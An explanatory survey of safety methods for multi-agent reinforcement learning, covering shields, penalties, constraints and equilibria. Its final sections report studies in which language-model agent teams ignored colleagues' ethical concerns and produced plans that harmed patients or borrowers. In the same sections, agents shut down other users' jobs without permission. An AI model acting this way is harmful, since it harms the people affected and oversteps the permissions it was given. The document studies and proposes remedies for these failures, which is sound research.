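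No fixed penalty weight could make the delivery robot mix its two routes in the right proportion, and sometimes no fixed weight can make it choose a single compromise route either. Suppose a third route has a return of 7.5 and a cost of 2, between the short route (10 and 4) and the long one (6 and 0). If every trip must stay within a cost of 2, the new route is the best choice. But the short route scores highest when the weight is below 1, and the long route scores highest when it is above 1. At exactly 1, both score 6 and the new route scores 5.5.

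A larger penalty may also have little effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) trained a single simulated driver to cross a small town without hitting pedestrians. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 reduced total violations during training only from 112 to about 99. On a larger map, where the safe route required a long detour, the driver did not reach its destination with any of the six penalties tested.

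### Penalties that keep moving

With a Lagrange multiplier, the designer sets a limit and training searches for the penalty weight, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. Ramirez and colleagues describe a fixed penalty as a multiplier with a step size of zero, so its weight never changes. A badly chosen step size makes training slow or unstable, but it doesn't change the limit the agent must meet.

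The limit still does not guarantee that the final policy will respect it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small patrol problem. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, A and B, and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base. From the base it must go to A or B, and from either region it can stay or return to the base. Tossing a coin at every choice solves the problem exactly, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

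No set of fixed weights leads the agent to this solution. Let each step at the base earn 1 point.

- If A and B both earn less than 1, the agent does best by returning to the base every second step. That leaves half its time for the two regions, which need two-thirds.
- If either region earns more than 1, the agent stays forever in the one that earns more.
- If both earn exactly 1, every policy scores the same, including one that never visits B.

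A multiplier method moves between such weights, so the policy that remains when training stops may be wrong, as with the delivery robot. The agent might patrol only one region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multipliers during operation, as the buildings with the shared electricity limit did. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability 1, and that the reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to the step size. They assume that some policy meets all the requirements by some margin and that the agent has learned the best policy for each setting of the multipliers.

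A guarantee about long-run averages is useful for a patrol that lasts months but little help to a team searching one building, because the search may end before the average stabilizes.

The experiments of Ascari and colleagues also show that many violations can occur early in training. On the small map, a multiplier method had between 77 and 95 violations across cost limits from 0 to 0.15 and four step sizes, with no clear relation to the limit. These totals cover all of training, including the period before the multiplier has risen, so they don't show whether the final policies met their limits.

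### Rules that may be broken at a price

A multiplier acts on averages, but designers may want to correct a particular action when the team proposes it. A strict filter replaces an unsafe joint action with the closest safe one. It cannot do this when no joint action is safe, for example because a gust of wind has pushed two drones toward each other and neither can stop in time.

Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, handle this with soft constraints. A neural network first learns how each safety measure, such as the closeness of two agents, responds to the agents' accelerations. A central filter then chooses the joint action that minimises

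(distance from the proposed joint action)² + ρ(ε₁ + … + ε_K),

where each ε is the amount by which the predicted outcome breaks one of the K safety rules, and ρ is the price of breaking them.

This penalty is also fixed, but it applies only to the excess over the limit. Suppose a robot proposes to drive at 2 metres per second where the rule allows 1. The filter chooses the speed v that minimises (v − 2)² + ρε, where ε is the amount by which v exceeds 1. If ρ is 1, the result is 1.5, which breaks the rule. If ρ is 2 or more, the result is exactly 1, however large ρ is. Engineers call this an *exact penalty*. If the filter instead penalised the whole speed by minimising (v − 2)² + cv, it would choose v = 2 − c/2. Only c = 2 would give a speed of 1, and c = 3 would slow the robot to 0.5. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt from their criticism penalties that apply only to violations.

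If the robot's brakes can slow it only to 1.5 metres per second within this step, a strict filter has no solution. With ρ at 2 or more, the soft filter sets the speed to 1.5, the closest to the limit that the robot can reach.

In general, the two filters give the same result whenever a safe correction exists, provided ρ is larger than the largest multiplier of the strict problem. Calculating that threshold at every step would take too long, so Sheebaelhamd and colleagues set ρ to 1,000.

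They tested the filters on three agents that had to reach separate targets without colliding. Under normal conditions, neither filter allowed any collisions during or after training. Their results differed when the agents started from unsafe positions or when random disturbances hit them after each step. The table gives average collisions over 8,000 training episodes and over the tests that followed.

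| Condition | Measure | No filter | Strict filter | Soft filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe starts | Training collisions | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Unsafe starts | Test collisions | 1,387 | 137 | 53 |
| Disturbances | Training collisions | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |
| Disturbances | Test collisions | 1,500 | 678 | 41 |

The strict filter did worse because it let the original action through whenever it found no safe correction. This failure affected 21% of episodes with unsafe starts and 57% of those with disturbances. A strict filter that braked as hard as possible in such cases would have been a stronger baseline, so the results are better evidence for having a sensible fallback than for soft constraints themselves.

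Sheebaelhamd and colleagues conclude that safety didn't reduce the agents' ability to reach their targets. That holds for disturbances, but with unsafe starts the average reward was lower with the soft filter (−136) than without any filter (−94), a difference well outside the margin of error.

The soft filter doesn't guarantee zero collisions. The penalty also depends only on the sum of the violations, so it is the same whether two pairs of drones each come 10 centimetres too close or one pair comes 20 centimetres too close. If the larger intrusion is much more likely to cause a crash, the designers should also penalize the square of each violation.

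### How a soft shield changes the odds

Soft constraints still treat an action as either obeying a rule or breaking it, while a soft shield works with the probability that the action will cause harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) use a written safety rule and uncertain sensor readings to calculate the probability that each action is safe. The shield then adjusts the policy so that it chooses safer actions more often.

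Suppose a robot in a corridor advances with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3 and retreats with probability 0.2, and that these actions are safe with probability 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0 respectively. In 100 choices, the robot would on average make 20 safe advances, 27 safe waits and 20 safe retreats, for a total of 67 safe choices. The shielded robot uses each action's share of this total as its new probability, so it advances with probability 20/67, or about 0.30, waits with probability 0.40 and retreats with probability 0.30.

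| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Product | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advance | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Retreat | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Written as a formula, with s(a) for the probability that action a is safe, the new policy is

π⁺(a) = s(a)π(a) / S, where S = Σ s(b)π(b)

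and the sum runs over all the available actions b. This is the ordinary rule for conditional probability: π⁺(a) is the probability that the robot chose a, given that its choice was safe.

The robot's overall chance of a safe step rises from 0.67 to

0.30 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 1.0 = 0.78.

If the robot were banned from advancing, it would wait with probability 0.6 and retreat with probability 0.4, and its chance of a safe step would be 0.94. The soft shield cuts the risk of an unsafe step from 33% to 22%, while a ban would cut it to 6%.

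Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is never less safe than the policy it started from. The reason is easy to see once the improvement is written out:

new safety − old safety = Var(s) / S,

where Var(s) is the variance of the actions' safety under the original policy. A variance can't be negative, so safety can't fall. Here the variance is 0.074, and dividing by 0.67 gives the increase of 0.11.

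The same formula shows when a soft shield has no effect. If all the actions are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the robot's action probabilities stay the same. They also stay the same if the robot is certain to advance, because rescaling a single probability of 1 gives 1 again. The shield has much more effect on a robot that is undecided between several actions than on one that strongly favors a single action.

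Training can teach a policy to offset the shield. If advancing earns a high reward, the original policy can learn to advance 70% of the time, wait 19% and retreat 11%. The shield turns these into 50%, 30% and 20%, the same probabilities the robot had before the shield was installed. Yang and colleagues recognise that training through the shield can still encourage unsafe but rewarding behaviour, so they add a penalty, −α log S⁺, where S⁺ is the shielded policy's chance of a safe step. Removing the penalty increased violations. But somebody has to choose the fixed weight α, which again leaves the acceptable level of risk unstated.

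### Evidence from single agents

Yang and colleagues compared their soft shield with ordinary training and with a shield that rejects unsafe actions, in two grid games and a car-racing game. With accurate sensors, the soft shield had 50% fewer violations than ordinary training and 26% fewer than the rejecting shield, with slightly higher returns than either. The figures were almost the same with noisy sensors.

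The rejecting shield has to turn an uncertain reading into a yes or a no, so it treats a 40% chance of fire ahead as "no fire" and lets the robot walk in. In the racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with accurate sensors. The sensors detected grass beside the car but not the car's momentum, so an action could look safe and still carry the car off the track. A better model of the car would have addressed this problem directly.

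Soft shields usually look only one step ahead, so they don't account for risks that add up over several steps. In one game, Yang and colleagues found that looking two steps ahead reduced violations by about 20%, and looking three steps ahead reduced them by about 30%. But the time for each evaluation grew from 0.01 seconds for one step to 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four.

Ascari and colleagues avoid this calculation by applying the formula to whole manoeuvres defined by the designers, such as driving to the next intersection. A network learns from experience how likely each manoeuvre is to finish without a violation. When the network learned during the same run, violations on the small map were 75% lower than with a one-step soft shield, and about 80% lower than with either a fixed penalty or a multiplier. With a network trained beforehand, the reductions were 98% and 99%,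 but that network had already learned where the dangers were.

### Soft shields in a team

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) gave each agent its own soft shield and averaged the results over five training runs. They counted behavior as safe if it followed a rule chosen by the designers, usually a rule to cooperate, so the results are mostly about cooperation rather than physical harm.

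In the stag hunt, two players each earn 5 if both hunt a stag and 2 if they hunt hares, but a player who hunts a stag alone loses out. Unshielded agents almost always chose the hare and earned 1.99 on average. Agents with a shield against hunting hares cooperated every time and earned 5. In the centipede game, players take turns, and either one can end the game early for a small advantage. Unshielded agents earned 43 on average, with wide variation, while agents with a shield against stopping early earned 100.5 every time. The shielded agents had a compliance rate of 100%, compared with 83% for the unshielded agents.

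The perfect scores came from shields that gave every action but one a safety of zero. Such a shield bans the others, so these results, though strong, are not evidence for soft shielding. When Chatterji and Acar instead used a graded shield in the stag hunt, to make agents hunt stags 60% of the time, the agents did so 58% of the time and earned a reward of 2.57.

A better test is a version of the stag hunt played on a grid. To hunt the stag, two agents have to find it and each other, but they can harvest plants instead. The weak shield called for cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, while the strong shield called for it wherever they were. The table shows averages per episode.

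| Shield | Stags caught together | Penalties for hunting alone | Reward after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.09 | 5.5 | 16 |
| Weak | 12.8 | 14.3 | 80 |
| Strong | 77.3 | 11.1 | 393 |

The shields greatly increased cooperation and reward, and the agents followed the rules about 95% of the time. But the agents incurred the penalty for hunting alone, the only direct harm in this game, at least twice as often. This happened because they made far more attempts, even though each attempt was much less likely to fail. If each failure had destroyed a robot, the team would have lost fewer robots without the shields.

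Chatterji and Acar also shielded only some of the agents in a five-player game. Each player could keep some money or put it into a common pot, which was multiplied by a varying factor and divided equally. Shielded players always contributed. When the average factor was between 1 and 5, contributing helped the group at the contributor's expense, and both cooperation and total reward rose with the number of shielded players. When the average factor was 0.5, contributions lost half their value on average, so the shielded players made the group poorer.

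Unshielded players cooperated more if they used the same neural network as the shielded ones. Training the shielded players changed the shared network, and this changed how the unshielded players acted, even when it lowered their own rewards. On the grid with five agents, shielding just two was enough for the group that fully shared a network to catch clearly more stags than the groups that shared less. Without any shields, however, the fully shared group did worst of all. Shielding a few robots may therefore influence the rest, but only through training, and nothing stops an unshielded robot from taking a dangerous action afterwards.

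### A guarantee without a ceiling

Chatterji and Acar prove that a shielded joint policy is at least as safe as the same joint policy without shields. By this they mean that, in every state, each agent is at least as likely to take a safe action, according to its own shield, as it would be without shields. The proof applies the result of Yang and colleagues to each agent in turn.

They add that the shielded team is strictly safer whenever an unshielded agent breaks its rule. This isn't quite right, because an agent that always takes the same risky action breaks its rule, but the shield doesn't change its behavior.

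Even the part of the theorem that holds gives little information about total harm. If ten robots each face the corridor choice independently, shielding raises each one's chance of a safe step from 67% to 78%. The chance that all ten are safe rises from 2% to 8%, which is the improvement the theorem guarantees. But at least one robot still comes to harm 92% of the time, and no reasonable safety limit for the team would allow that much risk.

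The theorem also compares acting with and without shields only for the same policy in the same state. It doesn't compare a team trained with shields to a team trained without them, because those teams learn different policies and reach different states.

### Impossible or merely costly

The choice between preventing and discouraging violations is older than these methods. Researchers who design rules for societies of software agents distinguish *regimentation*, which makes a violation impossible, as a hard shield does, from *enforcement*, which leaves it possible but attaches consequences, as a penalty does. *Ubi Lex Ibi Poena* set out the two approaches for electronic institutions. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre express the difference in terms of games. Regimentation removes the forbidden move, while enforcement changes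 the payoffs so that a rational player won't choose it.

The main argument for regimentation is predictability. Agents make mistakes, but an agent can't mistakenly take an action that the system makes impossible. Regimentation is also simpler to understand. The main argument for enforcement is that rule-makers make mistakes too. They can't foresee every situation, and an agent facing one they missed may have a good reason to break a rule. Some rules can't be regimented at all, such as the duty to return a library book within two weeks.

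Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, add that regimentation restricts agents' autonomy and that a central authority becomes impractical in large, widely distributed systems. The concern about autonomy matters most when the agents have different owners. It matters little for a rescue team whose robots all belong to one fire department, although the concern about scale still applies.

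Sanctions that are too low don't deter anyone, and very high ones can backfire. If a robot loses its entire score for the first collision, it has no reason to avoid a second. Deterrence also depends on detection. Yan and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents weight the penalty for a violation by the probability that somebody notices it. If violations are noticed 30% of the time, a fine of 10 deters only those that gain less than 3.

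Somebody also has to impose the sanction. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an agent called alice has three seconds to complete a task and is fined if she fails, unless she is in an emergency. A second agent, bob, must then collect the fine within two seconds or be removed from the system. Enforcement can therefore allow for exceptions such as emergencies, but the enforcer needs a rule and a sanction too. Grossi and colleagues find that this regress ends only if the last set of rules is regimented or enforced automatically.

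They also describe a compromise in which the system lets an action happen and undoes it if the result is unacceptable. Their example is a ban on throwing a six. Strict regimentation would have to forbid throwing the die at all, but a system that can reverse a throw only needs to cancel the sixes. This approach requires actions that can be undone, so it can work for a database but not for a robot that has fallen through a floor.

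### When discouragement is enough

Whether the harm can be undone is the best single guide to choosing between a penalty and a ban. If a warehouse robot scrapes a shelf and the repair takes an hour, a penalty equal to an hour's work lets the robot take a tight turn when the expected benefit outweighs the risk. Banning every turn that might cause a scrape would lose more work than the scrapes do.

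Discouraging an action also has an advantage over forbidding it when a rule has useful exceptions. For example, a robot should normally stay half a metre away from people, but it has to come closer to pull somebody out of rubble. Designers can write exceptions into a hard shield if they can list them, but when they can't, a soft shield at least leaves the rescue possible.

A third reason to discourage risky actions rather than forbid them is that safety estimates are uncertain. Suppose a hard shield bans any action whose estimated probability of being safe is below 0.45. If the estimate for advancing rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the robot goes from never advancing to advancing half the time. Under the soft shield, the same change raises the probability of advancing only from 0.30 to 0.35. The soft shield limits the effect of small errors, but it doesn't protect against dangers it misses altogether.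 If it wrongly rated advancing as perfectly safe, the robot would advance slightly more often than it would without a shield.

Discouraging risky actions does not help when a single failure is unacceptable. A robot that advances with probability 0.30 at each decision has an 83% chance of advancing at least once in five decisions. For a robot carrying an injured person across a weak floor, making the dangerous move less frequent only delays it.

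Designers can combine the two approaches by giving the soft shield a safety floor. Any action below the floor gets a probability of zero, and the formula applies to the rest. With a floor of 0.9, the robot in the corridor can't advance, and its next step is at least 90% safe whatever policy it has learned. Designers can also set the floor to meet a risk limit for the whole team. Three robots that each make 20 decisions have 60 chances to fail, so a total risk of 5% allows about 0.08% per decision, and every action would need to be at least 99.92% safe. If no action is that safe, the robots need a fallback, such as a soft constraint that picks the least dangerous option, and the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee also fails if the safety estimates are wrong, or if an action that is safe on its own becomes dangerous because of what another robot does at the same moment.

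## When individually acceptable behaviour makes an unsafe group

Suppose each of the three search robots has a 5% chance of being lost in a search, which is the per-agent limit, and the mission fails if at least two are lost. The chance of mission failure is about 0.7% if the losses are independent, but it can be anywhere from zero, if no two robots are ever lost in the same search, to 7.5%, if robots are only ever lost in pairs. The robots' individual records look the same in all of these cases.

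Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety is often "non-compositional", meaning that a group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has. This is true of mission failure but not of every kind of risk. Expected losses add up across agents, so limiting each agent's expected loss also limits the team's, whether or not the agents' failures coincide.

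### One fault for the whole team

The comparison of Plans A and B assumed independent losses. Now add a 1% chance per search that one fault, such as a bad software update, disables every robot. The chance of mission failure under Plan A becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0047 = 0.0146.

| Measure | Plan A, no shared fault | Plan A, shared fault | Plan B, no shared fault | Plan B, shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
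| Highest chance of loss for one robot | 4% | 4.96% | 20% | 20.8% |
| Expected number of losses | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Chance of any loss | 11.5% | 12.4% | 21.6% | 22.4% |
| Chance of mission failure | 0.47% | 1.46% | 0.41% | 1.40% |

Plan A still meets a limit of 5% per robot, but its missions fail three times as often as before. The choice between the plans now changes the chance of mission failure by only 0.06 percentage points, while halving the probability of the shared fault would reduce it by about 0.5 percentage points.

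Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and spare robots are a poor defence against it. With a fourth robot that also has a 4% risk, the mission would fail only if the team lost three. Without the shared fault, the fourth robot cuts the chance of mission failure from 0.47% to 0.02%. With the fault, the chance falls only from 1.46% to 1.02%, and no number of extra robots can bring it below 1%. A shared fault also weakens the case for accepting the loss of a member.

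A fault this rare is also easy to miss, because a team has a 37% chance of completing 100 searches without encountering it. Once it has occurred a few times, it is much easier to see in a record of simultaneous losses than in each robot's own record. On average, in 1,000 searches under Plan A, independent losses would destroy all three robots together about 0.06 times, while the shared fault would do so about ten times.

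### Identical policies

Robots of the same model usually share software, sensors and maps, and many training methods use a single neural network for the whole team. If that network classifies a rotten floor as sound, every robot makes the same mistake.

Identical policies can cause congestion even when the agents have correct information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 language-model agents each had one job to run on either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 first chose A. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight still waiting then all returned to A. This happened in all 12 groups. Jobs finished sooner when the agents could not see the request counts.

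In a later test, nine jobs remained and the agents learned that A had recovered from a failure. With m requests to A and b to B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2),

so the agents could have completed eight. In all 24 runs where one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, also had a description of how A might recover, all nine agents chose A and completed six. Selfishness doesn't explain this, since an agent that switched to B would have been certain to finish its job, compared with a two-thirds chance at A. The agents had the same evidence and responded to it in the same way.

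Agents with identical policies can still spread out if they randomise their choices. If each of the nine had chosen B with probability 0.28, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues also gave each agent a number but no instruction on how to use it. For two of the models, agents with different numbers spread their requests and completed more jobs than agents with the same number.

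These agents were deployed together without joint training, and the harm was lost work rather than damage. The same pattern could be dangerous for robots. If a floor can hold only one robot and three robots receive the same correct message that it is clear, all three may drive onto it.

Anderson is concerned with correlated misbehaviour in copies of one language model. If something in a shared environment makes one copy misbehave, the others are likely to do the same, so a monitor should be a different model, ideally from a different family. The evidence comes from a few incidents, and Anderson acknowledges that nobody yet knows how strongly such behaviour spreads. Variety also has drawbacks. Three different controllers for three robots would each need their own tests, engineers would gain less operating experience with each, and all three could still fail because of a wrong map.

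### When several agents err together

Even without a common cause, mistakes can be worse in combination than separately. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures this as

Δ_joint − (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ),

where Δ_joint is the rise in expected safety cost when m agents change their actions together, and Δᵢ is the rise when only agent i does. For two robots waiting at the narrow doorway, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are zero, because only entering together causes a collision.

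The paper also proves that when m agents act on slightly wrong observations, the added cost has an upper limit that grows with m². Three affected agents therefore have a limit nine times that of one. One factor of m comes from the probability that the team's joint action changes, and the other from how much such a change can add to the cost.

Actual costs can grow much more slowly. In a task where six agents control two robotic hands, policies trained with MACPO had an average cost of 66 when observations were accurate. Random sensor noise raised it to 96 when it affected one agent, 107 when it affected two and 129 when it affected three. Under policies trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian, the same noise caused no safety cost. The agents in each team had trained together, so joint training alone does not determine how well a team tolerates errors.

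The affected agents in these tests were chosen at random, so the results don't show which agents matter most, and some could matter much more than others. For example, when two robots hold doors open for a third, a mistake by either of them can trap the third robot, while a mistake by the third may not harm the others. Designers therefore need to test each agent's failure separately, as well as how many failures the team can survive.

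### Using up a shared limit

Most of the teams discussed so far shared a common reward. If robots belong to different owners and each earns its own reward, a team limit gives every robot a reason to take as much of the permitted risk as it can before the others do.

The standard concept for such situations is the *generalised Nash equilibrium*. Let F be the set of joint policies that satisfy the shared constraints, and Rᵢ(π) the expected return of agent i. A joint policy π* in F is a generalised Nash equilibrium if

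Rᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ Rᵢ(π*)

for every agent i and every policy πᵢ that keeps the joint policy in F. In words, no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour within the shared constraints. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each agent's options are fixed. Here they depend on the others, because risk that one agent has taken is no longer available to the rest.

The two agents in the earlier example gain 100√Δ₁ and 50√Δ₂ from their shares of a 5% risk limit. Each always gains from a larger share, so every split that uses the full 5% is an equilibrium. We now also assume that each percentage point of risk adds 3 to the group's expected damage, none of which falls on the agent that took the risk.

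| Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Total gain | Gain minus damage | Equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8% | 0.7% | 20.8 | 10.4 | no |
| 4% | 1% | 25.0 | 10.0 | yes |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 23.7 | 8.7 | yes |
| 5% | 0% | 22.4 | 7.4 | yes |
| 0% | 5% | 11.2 | −3.8 | yes |

All five outcomes respect the safety limit. The group does best when the agents leave part of that limit unused, which selfish agents would never do. If agent 2 acts first and uses all of it, the group ends up worse off than if neither agent had taken any risk.

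Capping each agent's share would prevent the worst outcome. Charging agents 3 for every percentage point would lead them to the best outcome, because they would then bear the damage themselves. Like any sanction, the charge works only if somebody enforces it.

### Equilibria among agents that share a reward

An equilibrium can be poor even when the agents cooperate. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) study agents that train together for a single reward and must be safe at every step. Their method finds a *person-by-person optimal* joint policy, which no single agent can improve by changing only its own policy. It may be worse than the *team-optimal* policy, which is the best joint policy overall.

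Each agent learns a safety policy, which tries only to avoid violations, and a task policy, which pursues the reward. The algorithm first finds the states from which the joint safety policy would keep the team safe forever. Within this set, agents may pursue the reward, but only with joint actions that keep the team in it. Outside the set, they follow their safety policies. These rules account for states where a violation is already unavoidable, such as when the robot is too close to the wall to brake.

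As in MACPO, the agents update one at a time. With ten agents and five actions each, an update involves 50 options per state instead of 9.8 million joint actions. Li and Azizan prove that the safety policies converge to a Nash equilibrium and the task policies to a generalised Nash equilibrium. The proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions and no randomness.

An approximate version of the algorithm, MADAC, uses neural networks to handle larger problems. In the reported experiments, it earned much higher rewards than existing methods on safety benchmarks, with fewer violations. These results are evidence for the algorithm, but the proofs don't extend to the neural networks.

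Such a team can get stuck if, for example, a weak floor can hold only one robot. Robot 1 uses the floor and earns the team 1 point, while robot 2 could earn the team 5 points there. If robot 1 leaves, the team loses a point, and if robot 2 enters before robot 1 leaves, the floor collapses. Neither robot can improve the result alone, so the joint policy is a generalised Nash equilibrium that earns a fifth of the available reward.

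The same problem can affect safety itself. The method gives a joint safety policy a score of zero if it avoids violations forever and a negative score if it leads to one. The later the violation, the closer the score is to zero. Suppose two robots are holding up a beam under a ceiling that will collapse in ten steps. They can escape if they move together, but if only one moves, the beam falls on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a violation of size 1, staying scores −0.31 and moving alone scores −0.81. If both robots start with a policy of staying, neither will change it, although moving together would score zero.

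Li and Azizan acknowledge that their method may find a smaller set of safe states than the true one, and that the result can depend on the starting policies and the order of updates. Training from several starting points would therefore be a sensible precaution. Letting pairs of robots update together would solve both examples but would require checking more combinations.

### Harm that is nobody's job

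A group can also fail when its members do their own jobs properly but nobody checks the result. The best evidence comes from teams of language-model agents, which can write programs, use tools and send each other messages.

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on ten consulting tasks and two programming tasks, each with a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one. The teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics across all 12 tasks. When a bank asked for ways to increase its lending profits, a single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory lending. It scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. The team proposed a plan aimed at customers in low-income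 areas, and scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

Members with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, often completed their part without considering the overall problem. Some ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations. The gap depended strongly on the model. On the consulting tasks, it was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, than with Opus 4.1.

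The researchers built these teams from existing models without training the members together, as did the researchers in the two studies described below. Anderson notes that developers already train some models to work under a coordinating agent, so the models may have had some practice in teamwork. The results support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that safety tests on single agents don't show that a team is safe. They provide little evidence about teams that learn together under a shared safety cost, as in MARL. Joint training could teach agents to prevent harm that no single agent is responsible for, provided the designers include that harm in the cost.

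In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the gap. Each programming team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the team wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 cases among the 100 test patients, meeting the safety goal would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so every program had to miss at least one of the two goals.

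The share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most about 5 with two less capable models. In a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding false ones, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the others. A good result on one task therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave on another.

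Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but only 4 points more after adjusting for these three behaviours. This is a correlation, and another language model identified the behaviours from transcripts. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

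Deliberately changing who is responsible provides stronger evidence. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 |
| Safety lead only | 26 |
| Safety document only | 15 |
| Group chat | 12.5, not statistically significant |

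The safety lead was one of the eight coders, was responsible for the whole program, and could change any file. The manager wrote the document before dividing up the work, and it set out the safety requirements for the complete system. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, and probably worked by making the coders more cautious in their own parts.

Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either. In the news task, combining the lead and the document was again the most reliable remedy, but with Opus 4.6 the team was still 8 points behind a single agent.

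### When each agent works for a different person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies teams in which each agent serves its own user, the agents have no common goal, and all of them draw on one resource. It compares these teams to a single coordinator that serves every user, across 77 scenarios. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could send messages.

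| Shared resource | Measure | Team | Coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, relative to the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of accepted changes, relative to the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

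Self-interested GPT and Qwen agents fought over the computing budget, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually achieved a better group result, though it could harm the users whose jobs were affected. Inaction was a more common problem. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5.

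The failure at the clinic was closer to a safety failure, because urgent patients missed their deadlines. Teams often had the information they needed. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed. Communication didn't reliably help either. Opus 5 teams at the clinic succeeded 81.0% of the time when agents couldn't message each other directly and 69.5% when they could, although agents without direct messaging still shared the calendar and patient notes.

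Each failure needed a remedy that matched its cause. For the computing budget, adding a lead agent always helped the Claude teams. A lead combined with instructions to rank jobs by value brought teams of four and eight above the coordinator's score. At the clinic, instructions to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call raised success with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%.

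Giving a lead sole control of the checkout made almost no difference to the success of group orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders, 45.5% succeeded with no changes and 47.4% succeeded with a lead. Someone had nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out before the message reached it. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.
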